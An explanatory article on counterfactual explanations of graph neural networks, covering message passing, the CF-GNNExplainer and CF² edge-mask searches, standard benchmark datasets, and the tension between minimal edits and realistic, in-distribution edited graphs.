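# Minimality versus plausibility in counterfactual explanations of graph neural networks

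## Graph neural networks and counterfactual explanations

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the papers in a field, and edges that join some of them, such as chemical bonds or citations. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's prediction by presenting a changed version of the input for which the prediction differs. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations, but classifies it as harmless when a single bond is removed. That bond then appears to be the reason for the original prediction. Researchers usually search for the smallest such change because a short list of edits is easy to read. But the smallest change may produce a graph unlike any in the training data, in which case researchers can't tell from the new prediction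 alone whether the bond mattered or the input was just unusual.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph with $n$ nodes is usually stored as an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, has one row of features for each node, such as the chemical element of an atom or the words that occur in a paper. Deleting an edge changes a 1 in $A$ to a 0, and adding an edge does the reverse. Each deletion or addition is one edit.

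Two tasks are common in this field. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes of one large graph, for example classifying each paper in a citation network by topic. In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, such as a molecule.

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019), which introduced an early and widely used method for explaining these models, describes each layer in three steps. The layer computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current representations, which are lists of numbers. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours and combines the result with its previous representation to get a new one. Each layer extends a node's reach by one edge, so after three layers its representation depends on everything up to three edges away. For graph classification, the model adds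 a readout step, such as summing the representations of all the nodes, and classifies the result.

The standard example is the graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced with this update rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop added at every node, so that each node keeps some of its own information when it is combined with its neighbours'. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees $\tilde{d}_i$, which count the self-loop,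 so a node with two neighbours has $\tilde{d}_i = 3$. The two $\tilde{D}$ factors divide the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. Kipf and Welling chose this form because a simpler version could make the values explode or vanish as layers are added.

Deleting an edge removes one message and, because of the normalisation, increases the weight of others. Either effect can flip a prediction. In the path a–b–c, for example, node b has $\tilde{d} = 3$ and node a has $\tilde{d} = 2$, so the message from a reaches b with weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. Deleting the edge between b and c lowers $\tilde{d}$ for b to 2, which raises the weight of the message from a to 0.5, although the edge between a and b has not changed.

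### From a loan application to a graph

The idea of explaining a decision by a nearby alternative reached machine learning largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on automated decisions and European data-protection law. Their example is a person whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the model. An ideal counterfactual, in their account, alters as little as possible and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. To find one, they hold the model $f$ fixed and search for an input $x'$ that makes this sum small:

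$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part measures how far the output is from the desired output $y'$. The second part is a penalty that grows with the distance between $x'$ and the original input $x$. Raising $\lambda$ step by step forces the output towards $y'$.

For graphs, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, a survey of the field, give a definition of the same shape. In slightly simplified notation, the counterfactual for a graph $G$ is

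$$G^{CF} = \arg\min_{G'}\ \mathrm{dist}(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G),\ \ G' \in \mathcal{P}$$

The distance is often the number of edits. The optional set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the graphs that the domain allows. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), for instance, restricts its search to connected graphs because molecules and proteins are usually in one piece. In node classification, the condition applies to the label of one target node, and the edits normally stay in its neighbourhood.

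A counterfactual explanation has a short definition, but finding one can require a long search. A graph of 25 nodes has 300 pairs of nodes, and an edge may or may not join each pair. There are therefore 44,850 ways to choose two edits and $2^{300}$ possible graphs. Practical methods approximate the search, and many early ones only delete edges.

A counterfactual describes the model. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that it needs no knowledge of real causes and may not match reality. If deleting a bond changes a toxicity model's prediction from toxic to non-toxic, a chemist who broke that bond would not necessarily get a safe compound.

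### Factual explanations

Factual explanations, the older kind for graph neural networks, identify a part of the input, usually a subgraph, on which the prediction is supposed to depend. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph, within a size limit, that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the model's original prediction. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) formally define a factual explainer as one that seeks a subgraph with the same predicted label as the input graph $G$, and a counterfactual explainer as one that seeks a graph that differs minimally from $G$, remains plausible and gets another label.

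*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that a counterfactual made by removing the factual subgraph is not guaranteed to be minimal. For example, if a model recognises a ring of five nodes, the factual explanation is all five edges of the ring, but removing one edge may be enough to change the prediction.

Guo and colleagues claim that counterfactuals are also better at excluding bonds that tend to occur alongside a toxic group in a molecule without being part of it. Factual methods often include these bonds because they make the model more confident. Deleting them should not change the prediction, so a counterfactual search should leave them out. This holds only if the model's prediction doesn't depend on those bonds. If the model has learned to associate them with toxicity, deleting them may well flip the prediction, and the counterfactual would then correctly show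 that the model relies on a spurious correlation.

### The test data

Most experiments use the same few datasets. In the synthetic ones, researchers plant a motif, a small pattern of nodes and edges that determines the label, so they know in advance which part of the graph a good explanation should identify.

Ying and colleagues built Tree-Cycles for node classification by attaching 80 six-node rings at random places to a balanced binary tree with eight levels. The model classifies each node as part of a ring or part of the tree. The copy that Villia and colleagues used has 871 nodes and 971 edges.

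BA-2Motifs, the counterpart for graph classification, comes from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). Each graph has a random Barabási–Albert base, grown by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Half of the graphs also contain a ring of five nodes, and the other half contain a "house", a square with a triangular roof. The original paper describes 800 graphs, but later papers generally use 1,000, each with about 25 nodes and 25 edges. All nodes have identical features, so the model can only use the structure to classify a graph.

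Two of the molecular datasets, MUTAG and Mutagenicity, are easily confused. MUTAG contains 188 nitro compounds, with about 18 atoms each, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacterium. According to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), the chemists who compiled it found that mutagenicity was associated with certain groups of atoms and with the presence of three or more fused rings. Mutagenicity is larger, and *MAGE* (2024) counts 4,337 molecules in it, with about 30 atoms and 31 bonds on average. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists the two separately, but the "MUTAG" of the GNNExplainer paper has 4,337 molecules and is actually Mutagenicity, so results reported for "MUTAG" are not always comparable. In Benzene, a third molecular dataset, the label says whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, six carbon atoms in a closed loop,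 so the location of the motif is known in real molecules.

Cora is a citation network used for node classification. Kipf and Welling describe it as 2,708 papers on seven topics, joined by 5,429 citation links, with features that record which words each paper contains. Villia and colleagues count 5,278 edges. Cora has no planted motif, so explanations can't be checked against a known correct answer.

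### Three requirements that pull apart

A good counterfactual must flip the prediction, change the graph only slightly, and leave it realistic. Researchers call the share of inputs for which a method flips the prediction its flip rate, or validity, and the number of edits the explanation size. Realism is harder to measure, and only the optional set $\mathcal{P}$ enforces it in the optimisation problem above.

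In the BA-2Motifs dataset, counterfactuals of the same size can differ in realism. A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge across it. Adding that edge to a graph from the ring class produces an ordinary graph of the house class. Deleting one edge of the ring instead leaves five nodes in a line, a pattern that defines neither class. Both changes have size one, so if both change the model's prediction, distance gives no reason to prefer the realistic graph.

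A small edit can also flip the prediction without involving the motif. Villia and colleagues ran a brute-force search on this dataset, trying combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction changed. A single edit was enough for every test graph, but only 60 per cent of those edits touched the motif. The other 40 per cent were in the random base, which has no bearing on the true label. The model may have relied on the base more than it should have, or the edits may have made the graphs out of distribution, meaning so unlike the training data that the model's accuracy on ordinary graphs is no guide to its behaviour on them.

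Wachter and colleagues had already met the problem in tabular data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid codes, the search moved one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, which are grades no student has. When they rescaled each variable by how much it varies in the data, the two averages became 3.5 and 2.9, and most of the change fell on the exam score. A plain count of graph edits can't be adjusted this way, because every edge counts as one, whether or not chemistry permits it. Discussing images, where tiny changes can fool a classifier, Wachter and colleagues conclude that it matters at least as much for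 a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original.

**Minimality** can mean that a counterfactual makes the fewest edits possible, or only that none of its edits can be dropped. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define both for classifiers that work on lists of features, and the definitions carry over to graphs if each possible edge counts as a feature that is present or absent. A counterfactual with the fewest edits never contains an unnecessary one, but a counterfactual with no unnecessary edits may still make more edits than another. Suppose that deleting edges p, q and r together flips a prediction, that deleting only some of them does not, and that deleting a fourth edge, s, flips it alone. Then no edit can be dropped from {p, q, r}, but it is three times as large as {s}.

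Villia and colleagues report explanation size separately from "minimality", which they define as the share of smaller subsets of an explanation's edits that fail to flip the prediction on their own. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, RSGG-CE scored 0.99 on this minimality with an average of 4.67 edits, while the brute-force search needed an average of 1.57. A long explanation can evidently be almost free of redundant edits, though the comparison between the methods is rough because each average covers only the molecules whose predictions that method flipped.

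**Plausibility** is ambiguous too. Here it means how closely the altered graph resembles real data from its domain. This is close to the usage Amgoud and Cooper report, in which the new values should be similar to those seen in training. Other papers call an explanation plausible when it agrees with human reasoning. Ying and colleagues appeal to such agreement when they credit GNNExplainer with highlighting chemical groups already known to be mutagenic. A chemist may find such an explanation convincing even if the model relied on something else. A counterfactual may also be a realistic molecule even though its difference from the original makes no sense to the chemist.

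## Searching for the fewest edges to delete

The simplest way to look for a small counterfactual is to only delete edges. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022) does this with a search that follows the network's gradients. The method first appeared in 2021, and later work commonly uses it as a baseline. It explains node classification and deletes edges only in the target node's neighbourhood.

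### A mask over the edges

Let $A_v$ be the adjacency matrix of the neighbourhood of the target node $v$. The search multiplies it, entry by entry, by a perturbation matrix $P$ made of ones and zeros:

$$\bar{A}_v = P \odot A_v$$

A one in $P$ keeps an edge and a zero deletes it. The network's weights stay fixed, and only $P$ changes. Lucic and colleagues apply the mask before adding the self-loops, so a node never loses its own information. They recompute the degrees from the remaining edges.

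Gradient methods need quantities that can change gradually, and entries limited to 0 and 1 can't. The search therefore works on a second matrix, $\hat{P}$, whose entries are real numbers. It passes each entry through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Values of 0.5 or more then become 1, and smaller values become 0. In an undirected graph, a single number controls both matrix entries for an edge. Lucic and colleagues took the idea from *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016), which learns a similar mask over a network's weights to shrink the network.

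All entries of $\hat{P}$ start at 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, every edge is present at the beginning, and an edge disappears once its entry falls below zero. (The paper describes the entries as lying between 0 and 1, but the sigmoid of any such number is at least 0.5, so the search could then never delete anything.)

The cut at 0.5 is a step function, which is flat on both sides of the step and so has no useful gradient. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* handles a similar problem with a "straight-through" estimator, which computes the gradient as if the step had left its input unchanged. In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) use the same estimator in XPlore, their extension of CF-GNNExplainer, and acknowledge that the estimator biases the gradient. Lucic and colleagues specify only that they take the gradient with respect to $\hat{P}$ and not $P$.

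### The loss and the record of flips

The search adjusts $\hat{P}$ to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

The distance term $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ is the number of deleted edges. The prediction term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = -\mathbf{1}[f(v) = f(\bar{v})]\cdot \mathcal{L}_{NLL}(f(v), g(\bar{v}))$$

Here $f(v)$ is the original label, $f(\bar{v})$ is the label after the deletions, and $g$ is the same network with the mask built in. $\mathcal{L}_{NLL}$ is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that $g$ gives to the original label. Training normally makes this quantity small, but the leading minus sign makes the search increase it, which lowers the probability of the original label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 while the label is unchanged and 0 once it has flipped, which makes the whole term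 zero.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Cut $\sigma(\hat{P})$ at 0.5 to obtain $P$, and delete the edges that have a zero.
2. Run the original network on the resulting graph.
3. If the label has flipped, and the number of deletions is no larger than in the best flip so far, store this graph as the new best.
4. Compute the loss and adjust $\hat{P}$ along its gradient.

The search runs for a fixed number of rounds, 500 in the main experiments, and returns the stored graph. (In step 4 the published algorithm adds the gradient, although lowering a loss means subtracting it, as De Sanctis and colleagues do.)

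Until the predicted label flips, the prediction term pushes the search to delete edges. After a flip, only the distance term is active, and it pushes the search to restore them. If the label then reverts, the prediction term becomes active again. The search can therefore cross the decision boundary several times, and it stores the label-flipping graph with the fewest deleted edges of those it found.

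The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes deletions. A low $\beta$ makes the search more likely to find a flip, though it may delete more edges than it needs to, while a high $\beta$ may keep it from deleting enough edges to reach one. De Sanctis and colleagues derive a threshold for their version of the loss: the search removes an edge only if the slope of the prediction loss with respect to that edge's mask entry is greater than $\beta$. They also show that the total change at the minimum is at most $\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the most the prediction loss can fall. This bound limits the size of the edits but doesn't guarantee a flip, because the unedited graph also satisfies it.

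### A worked example

In a small example, a target node t has feature 0 and two neighbours, a with feature 1 and b with feature −0.6. Node b has one other neighbour, c. The network is a single graph convolutional layer with a weight of 1, and it predicts class 1 if t's score is positive and class 0 otherwise.

Counting self-loops, t and b have degree 3 and a has degree 2. The message from a arrives with weight $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} = 0.408$ and the message from b with weight $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 3} = 0.333$. The score is

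$$0.408 \times 1 + 0.333 \times (-0.6) = 0.408 - 0.200 = 0.208$$

so the prediction is class 1. Three edges are available for deletion. To compute the loss, let $p = \sigma(\text{score})$ be the probability of class 1, and set $\beta$ to 0.1.

| Deleted edge | Score of t | Predicted class | $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.208 | 1 | −0.594 | −0.594 |
| t–a | −0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
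| t–b | 0.500 | 1 | −0.474 | −0.374 |
| b–c | 0.163 | 1 | −0.615 | −0.515 |

Deleting t–a flips the label, so the counterfactual explanation is that the network puts t in class 1 because of its edge to a. Most of the change comes from losing a's message. The rest comes from the normalisation, because t now has degree 2, which gives b's message more weight. Deleting t–b instead removes the only negative message and makes the network more confident in class 1.

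The gradient points the same way. At the unedited graph, the slope of $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is 0.12 for the mask entry of t–a, −0.09 for t–b and 0.01 for b–c. With $\beta = 0.1$, only t–a passes the threshold of De Sanctis and colleagues, and the search deletes it. With $\beta = 0.5$, no edge passes, so the search deletes nothing, even though a single deletion would be enough to change the prediction. A trained network can have much steeper slopes, so these values don't carry over to real experiments. But the slope always contains the factor $1 - p$, so it is flattest where the network is most confident.

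Oddly, the counterfactual has the highest loss of the four graphs (last column of the table). The prediction term is negative before a flip and zero after it, so under this formula the unedited graph always has a lower loss than any counterfactual. The search uses the loss only for direction and takes its answer from the record in step 3.

Changing b's feature slightly, to −1.1, produces a tie between two counterfactuals of size one. The original score is then 0.042. Deleting t–a still flips the label, with a score of −0.449, but deleting b–c now flips it too, with a score of −0.041. The edge b–c doesn't touch t, and c's feature can't reach t through a single layer. Deleting the edge only lowers b's degree, which increases the weight of b's message. If the search finds both counterfactuals, it returns the one it found last, because a new flip replaces a stored one of equal size. A chemist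 or a fraud analyst would probably read "t is connected to a" and "b is connected to c" as very different reasons.

### No guarantee of the smallest flip

*Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (Verma, Medya and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the smallest set of edits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. The proof relies on adding edges and doesn't directly cover searches that only delete them, but those searches can also be large. In BA-Shapes, one of the datasets that Lucic and colleagues used, the average neighbourhood has about 1,106 edges, so there are roughly 225 million ways to delete three.

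An exhaustive search is practical when there are few things to delete. *RACE* (2026) explains networks whose edges come in several types, and it deletes whole types instead of single edges. It tries every combination in order of size, which takes 0.1 seconds for three types and 10.3 seconds for ten, and either returns a certified minimum or reports that no combination works. When CF-GNNExplainer returns nothing, the user doesn't know whether no flip exists or the search missed one. De Sanctis and colleagues note that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum close to the original graph, so they add a little random noise at the start to make this less likely.

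### The original experiment

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets from the GNNExplainer paper. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid replaces the rings with three-by-three grids of 12 edges each. BA-Shapes attaches five-node houses to a Barabási–Albert graph and has four classes: the top, middle and bottom of a house, and everything else. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on each dataset, with at least 87 per cent accuracy on the test nodes.

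Lucic and colleagues compared their method with four baselines. The random baseline fills $\hat{P}$ with random numbers, repeats this for as many rounds as the main method runs, and keeps the smallest set of deletions that flips the prediction. The second baseline keeps only the edges in the target's immediate neighbourhood, and the third deletes only those edges. The last deletes the subgraph that GNNExplainer ranks as most relevant. GNNExplainer also learns a mask over the edges, but the user has to choose the size of the subgraph in advance, so Lucic and colleagues tried sizes from one edge up to the size of the motif.

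The table compares CF-GNNExplainer with the random baseline. Lucic and colleagues define "accuracy" as the share of explanations that delete only edges inside the motif. It covers only nodes that the network originally placed in a motif.

| Dataset | Method | Nodes with no flip | Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 21% | 2.09 | 94% |
| Tree-Cycles | Random | 0% | 4.70 | 63% |
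| Tree-Grid | CF-GNNExplainer | 7% | 1.47 | 96% |
| Tree-Grid | Random | 0% | 9.06 | 77% |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 39% | 2.39 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | Random | 0% | 503.31 | 17% |

The explanations are short. On BA-Shapes, the method deleted an average of two to three edges from neighbourhoods of more than a thousand edges. Deleting GNNExplainer's subgraph worked much worse, leaving the predictions for 35 to 90 per cent of nodes unchanged, depending on the dataset and the size of the subgraph. Lucic and colleagues concede, though, that GNNExplainer was not designed for this task.

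Nine random deletions would rarely all fall inside a 12-edge grid, yet the random baseline has an accuracy of 77 per cent on Tree-Grid. The published accuracy figures may therefore be closer to the average share of deleted edges that lie in the motif. Either way, 96 per cent is a much bigger improvement over chance on BA-Shapes than on Tree-Grid.

The random baseline also only deletes edges, and it flipped every node. So a set of deletions that worked apparently existed for every node, including the 7 to 39 per cent for which CF-GNNExplainer's search found none. Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, distrust the zero scores and suspect that they were computed with true labels in place of predictions, which would weaken this inference. They reproduced CF-GNNExplainer's main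 results only after tuning its settings again. The *CF-GNNExplainer* paper gives a learning rate of 0.1 for all three datasets, but its official code uses 0.01 for BA-Shapes. *ATEX-CF* (2026) later reported that CF-GNNExplainer found no flip for about 81 per cent of correctly classified nodes.

None of the measures tested whether the altered graphs were realistic. Two measure how many edges were deleted, one as a count and the other as a share of the neighbourhood. Another counts flipped predictions, and Lucic and colleagues chose their settings to produce as many flips as possible. Accuracy comes closest to testing realism, and they cite it as evidence that their examples are informative rather than adversarial (designed to fool the network). But accuracy depends only on where the deleted edges were, so an explanation that cuts a ring in the right place gets a perfect score even if the training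 data contained no broken rings.

One baseline, which deletes every edge around the target node, suggests that this matters. It changed none of the predictions for motif nodes in Tree-Cycles or Tree-Grid, so the networks still classified a node with no neighbours as part of a ring or a grid.

### Adding the factual aim

A search for the fewest edge deletions tends to return only part of the pattern the network recognises. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a molecule that a network classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. A counterfactual search returns only three edges of this structure, while a factual search returns all of it plus edges from other carbon rings.

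Their method, CF², looks for a subgraph that meets both conditions. The prediction must stay the same when the network sees only the subgraph, and it must change when the network sees everything except the subgraph. If $M$ is a mask that marks the edges of the explanation, the two inputs are $A \odot M$ and $A - A \odot M$. Leaving out a similar mask for node features, CF² minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda\left(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\right)$$

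The first term adds up the entries of the mask and keeps the explanation small. $L_f$ is zero once the original label leads the runner-up by at least 0.5 in probability on the subgraph alone. $L_c$ is zero once the runner-up leads the original label by the same margin on the rest of the graph. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two conditions, and Tan and colleagues set it to 0.6, slightly in favour of the factual one. Raising the weight $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the predictions and less on size, the opposite of raising $\beta$.

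The extra condition made explanations cover more of the motif, but it also made them larger. On Tree-Cycles, 87 per cent of the edges that CF-GNNExplainer selected belonged to the motif, but they covered only 47 per cent of it. For CF² the figures were 85 and 74 per cent, and the average explanation grew from 3.44 edges to 5.81, nearly the size of the six-edge ring. The difference was larger on a subset of Mutagenicity in which the label always agrees with the presence of nitrobenzene. There, coverage rose from 39 to 89 per cent and the average size from 7.72 to 14.95 edges.

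However, coverage is an odd way to score a minimal counterfactual. If deleting one edge breaks a six-edge ring and flips the label, the ideal explanation covers only a sixth of the motif. CF² scores higher because it looks for edges that are enough for the network to recognise the pattern, as well as edges the network can't lose. It will probably suit a user who wants to see the pattern, but not one who wants the fewest deletions that change the label.

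### Only subgraphs

CF² and CF-GNNExplainer can only reach subgraphs of the input, because they multiply each entry of $A$ by a mask value and an absent edge is a zero in $A$. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the gradient also vanishes for absent edges, because the derivative of $P_{ij}A_{ij}$ with respect to $P_{ij}$ is $A_{ij}$, so the search gets no signal about them. Villia and colleagues note that other mask-based methods, such as RCExplainer, are also limited to subgraphs. For a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, this leaves $2^{25}$ candidates, about 34 million, out of the $2^{300}$ graphs on the same nodes.

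Considering only deletions shrinks the search space and makes the search easier, but it can exclude the natural answer. Verma and colleagues give the example of a node that is one edge short of belonging to a motif. Adding that edge would change the node's true class, which no deletion could do.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about the flips in the original experiment. Verma and colleagues count 360 ring nodes among the 871 nodes of Tree-Cycles, or 41 per cent. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 79 per cent of the test nodes. Unless the test set was very unlike the rest of the graph, many of the flipped nodes must have been tree nodes that the network reclassified as ring nodes after the deletions. Deleting edges can't put a node on a ring, so the new prediction was wrong for every such node that the network had first classified correctly. The accuracy score didn't count these errors because it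 left out every node that the network had originally placed in the tree.

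## When deleting an edge produces an unfamiliar graph

In a graph convolutional network, deleting an edge gives more weight to the remaining messages at both of its ends, as in the worked example above. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the messages from a node's neighbours without weighting them, so a deletion doesn't change how much the remaining messages count. A graph attention network computes a weight for each neighbour and makes the weights at each node sum to one, so removing one neighbour raises the weights of the others. A deletion can therefore flip one model's prediction through a reweighting that doesn't happen in another.

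Deleting an edge that lies on a cycle breaks the cycle but leaves the graph connected, while deleting any other edge splits the graph in two. A ring-class graph in BA-2Motifs with 25 nodes and 25 edges has exactly one cycle, the five-node ring, so deleting any of the other 20 edges disconnects it. Villia and colleagues found many single edits in the random base of these graphs that flipped the prediction, and any that were deletions probably split the graph. Messages can no longer pass between the two parts, although the readout still includes the nodes in both. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explanation methods, reports that counterfactual molecules depart from the connectivity of the originals.

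Some domains also have rules about which graphs can exist. In chemistry, valence is the number of bonds an atom forms, normally four for carbon and one for hydrogen. Deleting a bond can't give an atom too many bonds, but it can leave it with too few. Many datasets leave out hydrogen atoms, and chemistry software then makes up for the missing bonds by assuming extra hydrogens. If the hydrogens are nodes in the graph, the atom still has too few bonds. In *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, He and colleagues use valence as their example of a rule that a counterfactual may break. Deleting an edge is less of a problem in citation networks, since a paper with one fewer citation is still possible.

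### Invalid, rare and internally unusual graphs

An edited graph may break a rule of its domain, be rare in the training data, or produce an internal representation unlike those the model computed during training. None of these implies the others. A real molecule with an uncommon ring size may be rare in the training data even though it obeys every chemical rule. An impossible molecule can produce an ordinary internal representation if the model's input leaves out the detail that makes the molecule impossible.

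A rare input can also have an ordinary-looking representation. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, compared a model's representations of whole molecules with its representations of fragments that explanation methods had selected from toxic molecules. The fragments were valid pieces of toxic molecules, but their representations lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the model classified them as non-toxic. A check that only measured distance from the training data might have accepted them. (The comparison used two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances.)

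If researchers block a message inside the network instead of deleting the edge, the input graph stays as familiar as before. But Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the internal computation may be one that never occurred in training. Even without such interference, a graph can combine common degrees and cycle lengths in a way that produces an unusual representation. This matters because almost every molecule in a dataset occurs only once, so researchers have to judge rarity by such summary properties.

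A chemist who wants to make the edited compound needs it to obey the rules of chemistry. The edited graph's rarity and the model's internal representation of it matter more for interpreting a flipped prediction, because they affect whether the model's accuracy on ordinary graphs carries over to the edited one.

### Opening a ring

In Tree-Cycles, deleting one edge of a six-node ring leaves a path attached to the tree. No rule forbids a path, and it contains no cycles, like most of the tree around it. But most nodes on the path have two neighbours, while every node in a complete binary tree except the root and the leaves has three. The randomly added edges make the tree only a little less regular, since there are about 41 of them in the 871-node copy of the dataset. The tree, the rings and one connecting edge per ring account for the other 930 of its 971 edges. Chains of two-neighbour nodes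 therefore occur in the training data mainly inside rings, and a network might continue to classify the middle of the path as part of one. A loose end with a single neighbour, like a leaf of the tree, is the clearest sign that the ring is gone.

Deleting a bond from a benzene ring, by contrast, produces a graph that matches no real molecule. The six carbon atoms share some of their electrons around the whole ring, so chemistry software usually labels all six bonds "aromatic" instead of single or double. Deleting one leaves an open chain of five aromatic bonds, but aromatic bonds need a ring. The nearest realistic molecule of this shape has alternating double and single bonds and two more hydrogen atoms, so it is several edits further from the original molecule than the counterfactual is.

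Whether the model's prediction reflects any of this depends on its input. In the datasets that Amara and colleagues used, bonds have five features in Benzene but only one in MUTAG. Edges in the synthetic datasets also have one feature, even though they have no types, so a model trained on that version of MUTAG probably doesn't receive bond types. Without bond types, an opened benzene ring is just a chain of carbon atoms, which is common in organic molecules. A model that does receive bond types gets an aromatic bond at the end of a chain, a combination that should never have appeared in its training data.

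### Two readings of a flipped prediction

When deleting an edge flips the model's prediction, the edge may have carried evidence for the original label, or the model may only be extrapolating to an unfamiliar graph. Amara and colleagues describe this ambiguity for tests that remove edges, and Chen and colleagues raise it for counterfactuals.

One baseline in the original CF-GNNExplainer experiment deleted every edge around the target node, and its results show how extrapolation can produce flips. Lucic and colleagues report that it flipped 54 per cent of all predictions in Tree-Cycles and 39 per cent in Tree-Grid. It never changed the label of a node that the network had placed in a ring or grid, so all the flipped nodes must have been ones that the network had placed in the tree. Tree nodes make up about 59 per cent of Tree-Cycles and 42 per cent of Tree-Grid, so nearly all of them seem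 to have flipped.

If all nodes have the same features, as they usually do in these synthetic datasets, the network receives the same input for every isolated node and must give each one the same label, evidently "ring" in one dataset and "grid" in the other. In a counterfactual explanation, a tree node's edges would be the reason the network places it in the tree. This is true in the sense that the label changes without them, but the new label is only the network's output for a kind of input absent from its training data.

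Even when the edited graph is unlike the training data, a counterfactual accurately describes the model, because the prediction does change. Such a counterfactual is useful to anyone looking for ways the model can fail. But people usually read a counterfactual as the reason for the original prediction, and they expect the same edge to matter in similar graphs. That expectation may be wrong if the prediction changed because the edited graph was unfamiliar.

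Deleting edges that shouldn't matter is one way to measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Amara and colleagues did this on MUTAG and on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset they created in which each graph contains either houses or grids. They removed edges outside the known explanations before any inside them, and accuracy still fell. After they fine-tuned the model on graphs with the same kind of deletions, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Unfamiliar graphs can evidently cause errors even when the important edges are present.

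Fine-tuning also reduced the loss of accuracy from removing the important edges first. With 90 per cent of MUTAG's edges removed, accuracy dropped by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. Unfamiliarity may not account for all of the 0.07 difference, because fine-tuning changes the model being explained, which may have learned to use different evidence.

### When the ambiguity matters most

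CF-GNNExplainer deletes about 1.5 to 2.4 edges on average, whereas many fidelity tests keep only the explanation and delete everything else. In one comparison, Amara and colleagues kept the ten highest-ranked edges. An average molecule in their version of MUTAG has about 30 bonds, so this deletes roughly two-thirds of them. Their result on toxic fragments also concerns small pieces of molecules, so it is weak evidence that a molecule missing one bond is equally unfamiliar to the model.

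The size of the neighbourhood matters too. Two deletions remove about 11 per cent of an average neighbourhood in Tree-Cycles but only 0.2 per cent in BA-Shapes. Other things being equal, the smaller change should leave the input more familiar, but even a single deletion can disconnect a graph or destroy its only cycle.

The way a search chooses its deletions gives the ambiguity more force than the edge count suggests. Suppose that only 3 per cent of single deletions flip a prediction through extrapolation. A random deletion would then rarely mislead anyone. But a search through a graph with 25 edges has 25 chances to find such a flip. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

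$$1 - 0.97^{25} \approx 0.53$$

These numbers are only an illustration, and real deletions aren't independent. But a model that is reliable under random deletions can still fail on a few, and a search for the smallest deletion that flips its prediction is likely to find them.

### Hard and soft deletion

"Deleting an edge" can also mean different operations inside the network. Hard deletion removes the edge from the graph, so the network computes node degrees and attention weights from the remaining graph. Soft deletion keeps the edge in the graph but sets its weight or message to zero.

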